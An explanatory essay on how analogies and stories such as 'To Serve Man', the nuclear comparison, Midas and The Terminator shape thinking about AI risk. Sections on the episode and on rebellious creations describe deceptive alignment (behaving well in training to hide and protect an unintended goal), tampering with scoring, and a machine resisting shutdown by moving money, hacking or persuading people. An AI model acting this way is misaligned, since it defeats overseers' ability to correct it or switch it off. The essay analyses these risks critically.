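# Historical and Fictional Comparisons for AI: from "To Serve Man" to Nuclear Weapons and the Industrial Revolution

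## How does a comparison explain a new technology, and how can it mislead?

Scientists, politicians, company heads and journalists often explain artificial intelligence (AI) by comparing it with something their audience already knows. Some comparisons come from history, such as nuclear weapons, steam power and electricity. Others come from fiction, such as Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, the *Terminator* films, and "To Serve Man", an episode of the American television series *The Twilight Zone* about aliens who offer to help humanity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also lists the invention of fire, climate change and the human brain.

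Comparisons appeal to people because AI is technical and changes quickly, and because much of the public argument is about systems that nobody has built yet. Someone who knows a little about Hiroshima or the power grid can use that knowledge right away, though it may not be the right knowledge for understanding AI.

Several terms recur in that argument. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its makers or users intend. (In *deceptive alignment*, the system behaves as its overseers want because doing so serves different goals of its own.) An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in a thought experiment called the paperclip maximiser, in which a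 superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns whatever it can reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. A system can also be misaligned without being superintelligent or posing an existential risk, as when a simple program learns to pass a test by tampering with the scoring.

### From source to target

*Comparison* here means any metaphor, analogy or story that explains AI in terms of something else. A *metaphor* describes one thing as if it were another and leaves the inference to the listener, as when an engineer calls an AI system a black box. An *analogy* states the inference that because two cases are alike, what is true of the first should also be true of the second. The familiar case is the *source* and the new case is the *target*. When people speak of attacking a position or defending a claim, war is the source and argument is the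 target. Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, uses this stock example in *Metaphors for AI*, on her blog Making Science Public.

Metaphor and analogy overlap in practice. Matthijs Maas (2023), in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, uses the two words more or less interchangeably because people seem to process both in similar ways. Some metaphors are so familiar that nobody notices them. Engineers say that a model "learns" from data, for example, and design researchers cited by Nerlich complain that the word suggests the model generalises as a person would. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has warned that phrases like "AI thinks" can mislead scientists as well as the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reports her warning, still allows such terms as shorthand if their scope is explicit and nobody takes them for claims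 about what the machine can do.

An argument from analogy has a simple form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out roughly like this:

1. The source is similar to the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target has that feature too, or one like it.

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued in this way that there might be life on other planets. Like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons, so perhaps they support life too. Reid claimed only that the idea was "not unreasonable". John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected even that, because people knew so little about what else might matter. The logician Susan Stebbing judged the argument less harshly because its conclusion was so weak.

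*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences rather than its physics. Someone might add that governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by guarding the materials, and conclude that they could slow the spread of dangerous AI in the same way.

| | Source: nuclear technology | Target: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | Failures may be catastrophic and irreversible | Failures may be catastrophic and irreversible |
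| Known likeness | The same science yields power stations and bombs | The same models may help to design drugs and pathogens |
| Known difference | Makers need rare materials and complex plants | Models spread cheaply once someone releases their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
| Inference | Governments can slow the spread by guarding the materials | Governments can slow the spread by guarding what? |

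Even if both likenesses hold, they don't support the inference. Guarding uranium slows bomb-making because bomb makers need either uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to get. The bomb's danger gives governments a reason to guard the material, but it does not make the guarding effective. The analogy therefore depends on whether AI has an ingredient that is equally scarce and necessary. Weights that anyone can download are clearly not scarce. The specialised chips that companies use to train large models might meet both conditions, and a defender of the analogy would have to rebuild it around them.

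### Relations and surface features

The example depends on the distinction between relations and attributes, which Dedre Gentner, a psychologist at Northwestern University, made central to the study of analogy. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), she proposed that people who interpret an analogy carry over the relations between objects but not the objects' attributes. Her *Analogy* (2025) defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different things, whether or not the things are similar.

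An electric circuit, for instance, is like a plumbing system, an example that Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, also use. Nothing in a copper wire is wet. But a difference in pressure drives water through a pipe as a difference in voltage drives current through a wire, and for an ideal fluid the two laws have the same mathematical form:

Δ*v* = *iR* (voltage difference = current × resistance)

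Δ*p* = *Vk* (pressure difference = volume of flow per second × a constant for the pipe)

A pupil who knows that a narrow pipe lets less water through at the same pressure can work out that a higher resistance lets less current through at the same voltage. The pupil first pairs the parts that play the same role, pipe with wire and water flow with current, and gives each part only one partner. Anything that belongs to the connected system in the source (water) but is still missing from the target (electricity) then becomes what Gentner calls a candidate inference. People prefer to map relations connected by cause or mathematics over separate similarities, a preference she calls systematicity.

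The pairing also makes differences easy to see, even when the inference fails. Someone who pairs uranium with model weights will easily notice that uranium is a rare metal and the weights are a file.

An inference drawn from a comparison can still be false. Gentner asks that the pairing between the two things be consistent, that the inference not contradict what people already know about the target (the thing being explained), and, if they have a goal, that the inference be relevant to it. The idea that released model weights can be controlled like uranium contradicts what people already know about weights.

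A structural match is not enough either. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so. The swan analogy lacks relevance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nobody has found an acceptable general rule for determining relevance. The philosopher Mary Hesse required a causal link in the source case between the known similarities and the feature to be carried over. Her condition is too strict as a general rule, because mathematicians draw good analogies that involve no causes, but it seems about right for claims about what a technology will do to the world.

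A comparison can also mislead before any reasoning starts, because people tend to recall cases that look like the one in front of them. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015) in which people who had seen popular films such as *Jurassic Park* were asked to make a persuasive analogy for new situations with the same underlying structure as scenes from those films. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent retrieved the film and used it, compared with 30 per cent when only the structure matched. If that holds for AI, people who encounter a talking machine will think of films about talking machines, and may never think of a better parallel with no robot in it. In ordinary life, cases that look alike often do share a structure, and experts get better at recalling cases in their field by structure alone, but newcomers to AI are less protected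 from this error.

### Frames

A comparison can also steer an audience without any explicit inference, by framing an issue. Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993) describes this as selection and salience. A communicator picks out some aspects of an issue and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, while others stay in the background. The communicator may thereby define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. In Entman's example, the cold war frame in American news, reporters treated a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as its source, atheistic aggression as the moral offence and American support for the other side as the remedy.

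An official who calls AI a "product" similarly suggests that the problem is a defect that injures a customer, that a careless manufacturer is to blame, and that product-safety law is the remedy. Maas objects that this leaves out risks that arise while a company is still developing a system, as well as damage to fundamental rights that isn't a consumer harm. A frame can leave out such harms without anyone arguing that they are unimportant, so it is harder to check than an analogy, whose steps a critic can write down.

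Even a short slogan can imply a whole policy. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation contrasts "a Food and Drug Administration for AI" with "a Motion Picture Association of America for AI". The first implies that a government agency inspects and approves AI applications, the second that the industry regulates itself. Both lead the listener to picture AI as a distinct industry with a recognisable set of products. The essay instead considers AI a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that, like electricity, people use across the whole economy and that prompts further inventions.

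How much a comparison influences its audience is an empirical question. Experimenters have greatly changed people's choices by rewording a problem, but Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that readers adopted it, since they bring frames of their own.

### Three jobs for a comparison

People can use a comparison to describe a new technology vividly, to predict its effects, or to recommend a policy. Those who are good at vivid description often get credit for being good at prediction and policy too.

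Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks. They compared the lines in the spectrum of a glowing gas to the notes of a vibrating instrument, and looked for the patterns of frequency that an instrument would produce. The analogy was clear and guided their research for years, but its predictions failed, and quantum mechanics later explained the lines in an entirely different way. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann used an analogy more successfully. He noticed that a synthetic compound, meperidine, resembled morphine chemically and made the tails of mice curl into the same S shape, and he guessed that it might also relieve pain. The analogy gave him a hypothesis, but it took tests on animals and then on people to confirm it. (Both cases are in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.)

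Even when a prediction of this sort is correct, a doctor must still consider side effects, the alternatives and what the patient wants before prescribing. Likewise, someone who recommends a policy by analogy needs to know that it worked in the source case, that whatever made it work is also present in the target case, and that people want the same thing in both.

The debate over publishing AI research shows how this can fail. Some people compare it with computer security, where disclosing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders repair the software. The comparison is a reasonable description of how knowledge spreads, but it supports publishing only if the flaws can be repaired. Maas points out that AI may exploit weaknesses in society, which can be very hard or impossible to fix. For example, a grandparent's trust in a familiar voice can't be updated overnight the way a browser can.

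*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) calls fitting AI into policy models from elsewhere the "analogy trap". One of its complaints is that rules built around individual rights miss how AI reorganises decisions on a large scale. But it concedes that listing the differences doesn't provide a workable model, so people keep making comparisons, as the paper itself seems to do in its title.

### Fifty-five analogies

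Maas collected 55 analogies for AI from expert, policy and public debate and sorted them into five groups. He also traces the influence of metaphors through five stages, from invention to the courts. The table lists two analogies from each group and some of the concerns he associates with them.

| Group | What the terms describe | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | *Black box*: opacity, weak accountability. *Organism*: how machine behaviour develops and evolves |
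| Operation | How AI works | *Stochastic parrot*: mimicry without understanding. *Optimisation process*: pursuit of the wrong target |
| Relation | How people relate to AI | *Tool*: reliability and engineering. *Mind children*: the duties of a parent |
| Function | How people use AI, or could | *Nuclear weapons*: races between states, proliferation. *The new electricity*: use in every sector, effects on inequality |
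| Impact | Unintended risks, benefits and side effects | *Societal pollutant*: damage to online information. *Revolutionary technology*: change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution |

He uses the term "analogy" broadly, and the full list includes "software", which most people would call a plain description of AI. Some entries also conflict. As The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* observes, "black box" suggests that nobody can understand how a system works, while "organism" suggests something researchers can study and explain.

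Maas doesn't see this as a reason to reject any of them. He argues that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less tenuous and more or less suitable for a given purpose or set of values. A lawyer whose client wants to know why a bank's system refused a loan may do well to call the system a "black box", because the term draws attention to the missing explanation. A scientist who wants to find out why a model behaves oddly would do better to compare it to an "organism". Even the lawyer should be careful, since "black box" can also obscure the role of the people who chose the system and decided what it should do.

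This seems right about a comparison as a whole, but not about the specific claims drawn from it. "AI is like nuclear technology" is neither true nor false until someone says in what respect the two are alike. But the more specific claim that governments can contain released model weights as they contain uranium is false. Maas acknowledges that an analogy can mislead by missing a key trait of the technology or by attributing to it one that it lacks.

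The comparisons people find suitable also change over time. In *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025), again on Making Science Public, Nerlich compares two collections of metaphors that she sorted with the help of Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The August 2024 collection is full of crystal balls, oracles, language wizards and digital assistants. By 2025 she was finding funhouse mirrors, snake oil and doomsday machines, and she concludes that the mood had moved from wonder to criticism. The warnings had also become more exact, since "funhouse mirror" implies that the machine distorts what it reflects, while "double-edged sword" implies only that there is some danger.

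The two collections are not quite comparable because Nerlich drew the first from public talk and the second from academic papers. Part of the shift may therefore come from listening to scholars instead of enthusiasts. In a later note, she wonders whether a better-informed optimism is returning. The wider public did not simply become more negative about AI either. Nerlich also reports a January 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which followed more than 12,000 metaphors from a nationally representative American sample over twelve months. The metaphors grew warmer and more human, while the competence that people saw in AI declined.

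## What does "To Serve Man" say about AI?

If Americans' metaphors for AI have grown warmer, a story about friendly visitors may be a more useful warning than one about killer machines, such as *The Terminator*. The aliens in "To Serve Man" bring gifts and keep their promises, then take the grateful humans away to eat them.

### The story and the episode

The American writer Damon Knight published "To Serve Man" in the magazine *Galaxy Science Fiction* in November 1950. He wrote it in one afternoon, according to his account in PowerPop's *Twilight Zone*. He later reprinted it with twelve other stories in *Far Out*.

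Three aliens called Kanamits, who look like large upright pigs, appear before the United Nations. They say they want to bring humanity the peace and plenty they enjoy. They soon supply cheap, unlimited power, abundant food, and a device that disarms every army by stopping explosives from going off. They also start work on drugs to prolong life, and let groups of people visit their planet for ten-year stays.

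The narrator, a UN translator, trusts the Kanamits. His friend Grigori does not believe in disinterested kindness and wants to know what they stand to gain. Grigori takes a job at their embassy to learn the language, finds a dictionary there and later steals a book. The two men work out its title, *How to Serve Man*. Two weeks later the narrator returns from a trip and finds Grigori distraught, because he has translated the first paragraph and discovered that the book is a cookbook.

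Rod Serling, who created *The Twilight Zone*, wrote the television version, which CBS broadcast on 2 March 1962. The newsletter Auditory Anthology stresses how closely he followed Knight, down to the lie detector scene. But he changed the characters and how they get the book. In his version, a Kanamit leaves it behind at the United Nations, and Michael Chambers leads the American government code-breakers who work on it. Patty, who works for Chambers, translates the title, and the public takes it as a promise of help. A Kanamit says during a polygraph test that his people mean well, and the test indicates that he is telling the truth.

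Deserts become farmland, and force fields protect every nation, so governments disband their armies. People queue for trips to the Kanamits' planet, where they expect a paradise, and the Kanamits weigh each passenger. Chambers has no codes left to break and books a trip, while Patty keeps working on the text. She reaches the ship as he boards and shouts that the text is a cookbook, but a guard forces him inside. In the last scene, Chambers tells viewers that it hardly matters whether they are still on Earth, because sooner or later everyone will be on the menu, and then he gives up his hunger strike and eats.

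The television channel H&I reports that Knight did not mind losing his pig-people, who he thought would look like something out of a Disney film. He was annoyed, though, that Serling treated the alien language "as if it were just another kind of code".

The plot depends on the English verb "serve", which can mean to help people or to put food on the table. The linguist Arnold Zwicky (2020), in *to serve man*, adds that the Kanamits treat humans as farmers treat cattle, feeding them well in order to slaughter them. That might explain how a Kanamit passes the polygraph test, since a farmer can sincerely say that he looks after his herd. Or perhaps a polygraph designed for humans doesn't work on a Kanamit.

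### Servants or chefs

In December 2023, the *New York Times* columnist Maureen Dowd retold the plot of "To Serve Man" in *OpenAI, Elon Musk (who's the good guy), and the coming apocalypse* and called it "the story of OpenAI", the company behind ChatGPT. The month before, OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Ilya Sutskever, a founder who sat on the board, had told Altman of the dismissal himself and then reversed his position.

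Most of Dowd's evidence, however, concerns a slower change. She interviewed the founders in 2016, the year after they set up OpenAI as a nonprofit to keep watch over a dangerous technology. Sutskever told her, "We are explicitly not trying to enrich ourselves." Greg Brockman, another founder, said it wasn't enough to produce the technology and toss it over the fence for the world to deal with. By 2023, Dowd wrote, OpenAI was tossing plenty of alarming things over the fence, and Altman was more interested in investors than in peril. Elon Musk, a founder who had left, complained that a nonprofit he had given $100 million had somehow become a for-profit company worth $30 billion.

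OpenAI clearly changed, but Dowd does not show that its founders hid their real purpose from the start, as the Kanamits did. The historian Niall Ferguson (2023), in *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, gives a more mundane explanation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, needed so much computing power that a nonprofit could not pay for it, so Altman created a for-profit arm and sold Microsoft a large stake. The founders may have meant every word in 2016. If so, they differ from the Kanamits because they sincerely intended to serve the public and changed course when they needed more money. Dowd also concedes that nobody knew exactly why the board acted, so the failed dismissal is poor evidence that someone inside had discovered a hidden purpose.

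A later essay from ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, applies the episode to the whole AI industry. The author grants that AI greatly helps people write papers and code and make videos, but thinks many people are so fascinated by the technology that they gloss over lost jobs, threats to human existence and claims of "AI psychosis" (delusions that chatbots may feed). On this view, AI is probably both a helper and a menace.

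Much of the essay attacks AI companies' excuse that they often cannot know how their systems do what they do. The author accuses them of using this to escape responsibility, as if the systems had minds of their own, and compares them with social networks, which an American law known as Section 230 shields from liability for what users post. The author argues that the companies could test their systems far more thoroughly, but leave users to find the faults because testing is slow and expensive and they want to get ahead of their competitors. The author asks "whether we are dealing with servants or chefs" and concludes that developers must answer for what they build.

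That conclusion holds even if the companies aren't lying. A company may honestly be unable to explain why its system gave dangerous advice and still owe compensation, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite without knowing why the dog bit. The essay is less clear about who would make the companies pay. Its author has little faith in laws and regulations, and without a court or a regulator it is hard to see what holding the companies to account would involve. The comparison is also strained here, because the Kanamits could read their own book, while the AI makers in the essay say they can't read theirs.

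### Three warnings in one plot

People who cite "To Serve Man" may be warning that a company's promise hides its interest, or that an AI system's helpfulness hides its goals. They may also mean that the benefits are real and nobody is lying, but people stop checking because things are going so well. The parts of the story stand for different things in each warning.

| In the story | A promise conceals an interest | Helpfulness conceals goals | Real benefits lower people's guard |
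|---|---|---|---|
| The Kanamits | A company and its investors | An AI system | Whoever supplies the benefits |
| Power, food and peace | Cheap, useful products | Good answers and finished work | Higher output, new medicines |
| The lie-detector test | Founders' answers to reporters | Safety tests before release | An early check that nobody repeats |
| The title | The mission statement | The behaviour that testers see | The results so far |
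| The rest of the book | Ownership, contracts and accounts | The goals behind the behaviour | Costs that appear later |
| Boarding the ship | Depending on one supplier | Giving a system control that people can't take back | Giving up the skills and institutions that people would need to manage without it |

**A promise conceals self-interest.** Dowd's column and most of the ISACA essay make this point. Grigori asks what the Kanamits stand to gain. That is a sensible question to ask about any company, and outsiders can often find the answer. Reporters can find out who owns a company and compare its founders' old interviews with its present conduct, which nobody on Earth could do with the Kanamits.

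The comparison between the aliens and an AI company fails on motive. The aliens planned the harm before they landed, whereas a company can drift into it over successive funding rounds while its managers may still believe the mission statement. A company also needs living customers who can keep paying. Its interests conflict with theirs over price, privacy or safety, but they also overlap, unlike those of the aliens and the people they eat. Governments can also fine a company or change the laws it works under, while people in the story have no such remedy once their armies are gone.

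**Helpfulness conceals goals.** Here the alien is the AI system itself, and the danger is deceptive alignment, or good behaviour that serves a hidden goal. Developers train a system partly by scoring its responses and adjusting it to make high-scoring responses more likely. Suppose that during training a system comes to pursue a goal its developers did not intend, and that it can work out that they will alter the system if they notice. Behaving well is then the best way to protect the goal, at least until the system can safely act on it. The developers see the same good behaviour and high scores that they would see if the training had worked.

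Deceptive alignment requires a system to pretend to be aligned and to at least partly understand its situation, including who is testing it and what they will do about the result. Plenty of bad behaviour does not fit this description. A chatbot that invents a court case has made an error, and a program that openly tampers with its own scoring is misaligned but does not hide it.

The title and the text of the book fit this idea well. Patty's translation of the title is correct, and it agrees with everything the Kanamits do in public, but it is no guide to the next page. A safety test that looks only at behaviour has the same limitation. Some arithmetic shows how little people should conclude from the gifts. Suppose a diplomat starts out thinking there is a one in ten chance that the Kanamits are dangerous. If dangerous aliens are just as certain to bring gifts as friendly ones, the gifts give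 her no reason to change her mind. If only half of all dangerous aliens would bother with gifts, the chance that these are dangerous falls to about one in nineteen:

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.053

Good behaviour is some evidence of good intentions, but the evidence weakens as the possible deceiver becomes more capable and slips up less often. Helpfulness isn't evidence of a plot, because friendly aliens would help too. A viewer who knows the ending sees every gift of food as part of a trap, and somebody who thinks about AI that way can never be reassured. The diplomat would do better to look for something that dangerous aliens would do and friendly ones probably wouldn't, such as weighing the passengers. For AI, testers can compare how a system behaves when it appears to recognise a test with how it behaves when it doesn't, or study its internal calculations.

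The comparison fails on malice. The Kanamits already intend to eat people when they arrive. A misaligned AI system could harm people without any ill will, as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would, and it would have acquired its goals while being trained by the people it might later harm. Dowd reports a warning by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that AI could malevolently turn on people and manipulate them using what it had learned from books, including Machiavelli's. But an AI could also manipulate people without being malevolent. Patty had a book to translate, but a system's goals may not exist anywhere in it as readable text. Researchers who look inside a model find an enormous quantity of numbers.

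**Real benefits lower people's guard.** Chambers's job is to find out what the Kanamits' book contains. The Kanamits never order him to stop, but the world becomes so pleasant that his office has nothing urgent to do, and he decides to enjoy himself. The armies disband for much the same reason. These decisions would have been risky even if the Kanamits had been sincere, because people gave up their means of coping with a mistake before anybody had read past the book's title.

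This warning assumes the least about AI, because it applies even if no company lies and no system schemes. Ferguson quotes a similar thought from John Wyndham's novel *The Day of the Triffids* (1951), in which people farm dangerous walking plants for their oil. Bill, the central character, says people benefited a good deal from the plants "as long as the conditions were to their disadvantage". Then most of humanity goes blind, which gives the plants the advantage.

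The comparison is weaker for the gifts. The Kanamits' farmland and power supply worked well, and the harm came from a separate plan. With AI, the same capability may produce both the benefit and the harm. A program that does an accountant's work in a minute raises productivity and may put the accountant out of work, and the ISACA article mentions both effects. She can learn of that harm without translating a secret book. Many of AI's harms may also appear early and in public, which gives people a chance to respond that the passengers on the ship never had.

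### Other visitors from space

Scientists have also used aliens to argue that people are doing too little to prepare for AI. In a 2014 newspaper article, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superior alien civilisation sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that people would be unlikely to reply only that they would leave the lights on, but that this was more or less how they were treating AI. Russell has also told the story as an email exchange in which humanity replies with an out-of-office notice.

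Unlike in "To Serve Man", nobody knows whether these aliens intend to help people or harm them. The argument doesn't depend on their intentions, because the arrival of something far more capable than people would be reason enough to prepare. This makes the comparison harder to attack than "To Serve Man", but it supports a much more modest conclusion. It also assumes that the aliens are coming, so someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible will want evidence that it is before discussing how to prepare.

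Ferguson wrote his essay in April 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. He suggests calling AI "inhuman" rather than "artificial" intelligence, because engineers have trained a mind unlike ours to sound convincingly like us. "In effect, we are building the aliens", he writes. He draws on *The Dark Forest* (2008), a novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin about an alien invasion of Earth. Liu's characters reason from a few axioms. Every civilisation needs above all to survive, and civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. No civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, and a weak one may suddenly leap ahead in technology. The characters conclude that it is safest to destroy any civilisation you find before it destroys you.

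The axioms fit AI poorly, though the outlook would be bleak if they applied. A language model is not a civilisation, and people disagree about whether it would seek to survive or expand. Liu's civilisations are also strangers who meet across enormous distances, whereas a company designs and trains its model, can observe it over thousands of runs, and can withdraw it if something looks wrong. The suspicion in the novel comes from having no such access, although having it does not make a model safe.

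Ferguson soon moves on from the invasion. He imagines a system concluding from all it has read about climate change that it should get rid of people, but by the end he is less worried that a model will "decide" to wipe people out than that people will destroy one another by using models for bad ends. He quotes his colleague Manny Rincon-Cruz, who says that language models "don't manipulate atoms or bits; they manipulate us". His example is a Belgian father who took his own life after weeks of conversation with a chatbot about climate change. That death is serious, but one case cannot establish how often chatbots do this kind of harm, let alone whether they could lead to civil war. In worrying about a voice that people trust rather than an enemy in space, Ferguson is closer to Serling than to Liu.

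The Kanamits and Liu's invaders come uninvited, whereas people are building AI on purpose. Comparing AI to aliens conveys how strange and powerful it might be, but leaves out the most obvious option, which is to build it differently or more slowly.

### Does the story prove too much?

A long-standing complaint about the ending, made by a reader of Zwicky's blog among others, is that an ambiguous English word is most unlikely to match an equally ambiguous word in an alien language. Knight's version partly answers this. According to the Twilight Zone Wiki, a character in the story finds the language fairly easy and says that it even shares some idioms with English, and the translators had to learn the spoken language before they could read the written one. Zwicky takes the meal-time sense of "serve" to be a specialisation of the general one, so a species with servants who bring dinner might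 develop the same double meaning, though it would still be a remarkable coincidence.

The pun hardly matters for AI, because the warning works without it. Great Books Guy (2022) compares the episode with the Trojan Horse, which involves no wordplay. The Trojans accepted a gift without finding out what was inside. The title *Recipes* would have revealed the Kanamits' plan to Patty, but everyone could have made the same mistake with a book called *Man*. AI companies write their mission statements in ordinary human languages, and readers can understand the words and still not know whether the companies will act on them.

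It is more troubling that the story can be applied to so many subjects. In March 2018, after news that Facebook had mishandled people's personal data, an American newspaper published *To Serve Man*, a letter in which Barbara Ricci (2018) retold the plot and asked readers whether they too were suckers for Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg. During the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, Zwicky connected the title with slavery, under which owners treated people as livestock. PowerPop takes the episode as a commentary on the Cold War.

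A defender might reply that Ricci was right, since Facebook did offer a useful free service and many users did not know what it was doing with their data. If a story describes a common kind of bargain, it should fit many cases, and AI may be one more. That reply supports the warning about companies, but it means we learn nothing from the comparison about AI in particular and can't use it to show that AI is more dangerous than Facebook. Someone who wants to claim more has to point to something about AI that wasn't true of Facebook. Hidden goals would be one example, since nobody accused Facebook's software of having them. Another would be a step that people can't reverse. Facebook's users could close their accounts, though the company might already have exploited their data, whereas Chambers couldn't leave the ship.

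Another *Twilight Zone* episode, "The Gift", tells the opposite story. A friendly alien brings humanity a cure for every form of cancer, and a frightened mob shoots him and destroys the cure. Shrew Views' *Death to AI!* recalls the episode along with two films, *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951) and *Stranger from Venus* (1954), in which people also distrust or shoot a well-meaning visitor. The essay argues that people have always both feared and venerated intelligence, and that they are sure superior visitors want to kill them but also expect those visitors to save them from their own stupidity.

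Both stories come from the same series, so naming an episode can't settle the matter. Serling decided what each alien wanted, and a viewer who remembers only one episode has picked an answer before looking at any evidence. In both episodes, though, people act before they know what they have received. Chambers boards the ship before Patty has finished translating the book, and the mob destroys the cure without understanding it.

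One could argue that "To Serve Man" deserves more weight because people can't recover from being eaten, whereas humanity can survive losing a cure and may find another. That is a reason to insist on stronger evidence before taking an irreversible step, but it doesn't make such an outcome more likely, and waiting also harms people. Ferguson quotes Matt Parlmer, the founder of a machine-tool firm, who objected to calls for a halt to AI research because a halt would deprive sick people of possible medical breakthroughs. The strength of his objection depends on how likely the breakthroughs are, how long the delay would last, and whether anyone would use the time to investigate the risks.

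## What do other science-fiction stories say about AI risk?

The Kanamits in "To Serve Man" are aliens, but in most of the other stories that people cite about AI, humans build the danger, usually for a sensible reason, and then lose control of it. Sometimes the machine does exactly what they asked, but they asked for the wrong thing. In other stories it revolts, or carries out its orders at the expense of its users. A few writers have imagined less dramatic failures, in which the machine is too pleasant to give up or its rules don't cover the situation it faces.

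Sarah Dillon, who helped to lead a Cambridge research project on stories about AI, regards science fiction as a huge collection of thought experiments. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, she calls such stories "an important dataset". A commentator for the South African website Daily Friend (2026) similarly argues that today's debates about machine consciousness and machines running amok have long appeared in fiction. These stories can show which dangers people have imagined, but not how likely those dangers are, because films about machines that work properly would be dull.

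### Wishes granted too literally

In the Greek myth, King Midas asks the god Dionysus to let everything he touches turn to gold. His food and drink turn to gold too, so he begs Dionysus to take the gift back. Stuart Russell uses the myth in *Human Compatible* (2019) to explain misalignment and why a machine does more damage the better it pursues the wrong objective.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had drawn the same lesson from other tales in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. He also retold W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and soon receives it from his son's factory, as consolation for his son's death in the machinery. Magic in these tales carries out requests literally, and Wiener thought automation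 might too. He warned that anyone who starts a machine that works too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

His own example was a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsold bottles. Some invented figures show how this happens. Suppose the factory can make 100,000 bottles a month at 10 pence each, and customers will buy at most 60,000 a month at 15 pence. If the factory makes *q* bottles, the monthly profit in pounds is:

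profit = 0.15 × (the smaller of *q* and 60,000) − 0.10 × *q*

The owner wants profit, but he has told the machine to maximise *q*, so it makes 100,000 bottles a month. He takes in £9,000, spends £10,000 and loses £1,000 each month, when 60,000 bottles would have earned him £3,000. After six months he has 240,000 bottles that nobody wants. Up to 60,000, every extra bottle does add to his profit, so if he tests the machine while output is low, he will find that it does just what he hoped.

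He could tell it to maximise profit instead, but then it might save money by using thinner glass or skipping safety checks. Each correction works only if he notices beforehand what his instruction leaves out. Wiener returned to this difficulty in 1964, comparing "an inexorable machine" to magic because people must ask it the right questions in advance (reprinted in The Marginalian, 2019).

City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?* dismisses Bostrom's paperclip maximiser as very early science fiction, straight out of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". The two stories are similar, but that doesn't refute Bostrom's warning, since an old warning can still be correct. The article also says Bostrom believes intelligent machines will be hostile to people, but the paperclip maximiser isn't hostile to anyone.

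A better objection is that a modern language model, unlike the broom that doesn't understand the boy, can explain what Midas meant. Developers also rarely give a model a single disastrous command. But training could produce a stranger failure than those in the old tales. If the scores developers use in training reward something slightly different from what they wanted, the model could know what people meant and still pursue something else.

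### Creations that rebel

Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be clever enough to help and obedient enough to be safe, but Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Stories about machines revolting start from the same conflict.

The best-known stories about AI risk run from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) to *The Terminator* (1984), according to *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report that the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, published with Dillon's colleagues. Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature and abandons it in horror, and it turns to murder after people reject it. In Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and destroy their masters. In *The Terminator*, a military computer network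 called Skynet starts a nuclear war and builds armed robots to hunt the survivors.

People are to blame for different things in these stories. Victor neglects what he has made, so *Frankenstein* is a useful comparison for asking what a company owes the public after it releases a system. The masters in *R.U.R.* exploit their workers, and the play is a much weaker comparison if AI systems have no interests. Skynet's makers give it control of their weapons and try to switch it off too late, the only one of the three mistakes that would be just as dangerous if the machine felt nothing.

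The fear that machines will take over is older than computers. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of 150 years of writing about machines that evolve, identifies takeover by machines as the most prominent theme. Samuel Butler imagined humans as the servants of machines in the nineteenth century. Most of the writers it covers also thought it inevitable that machines would grow more intelligent. Readers can easily absorb that assumption along with the plot, even though people now disagree about whether to build such machines, and this is one of their main disagreements.

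### Hatred and robot bodies

Researchers who worry about AI often complain about *The Terminator*. They argue that a system would be dangerous even without malice if it had the wrong goals and enough competence to achieve them. Stephen Hawking said on Reddit in 2015 that the real risk was competence rather than malice. He gave the example of an engineer who floods a valley for a hydroelectric scheme without hating the ants that live there.

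A machine could also resist being shut down without hating anyone. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips can't make any once somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, as it would with almost any other goal. It wouldn't need a body to do so, because a system with internet access might transfer money, break into other computers or persuade people to act for it.

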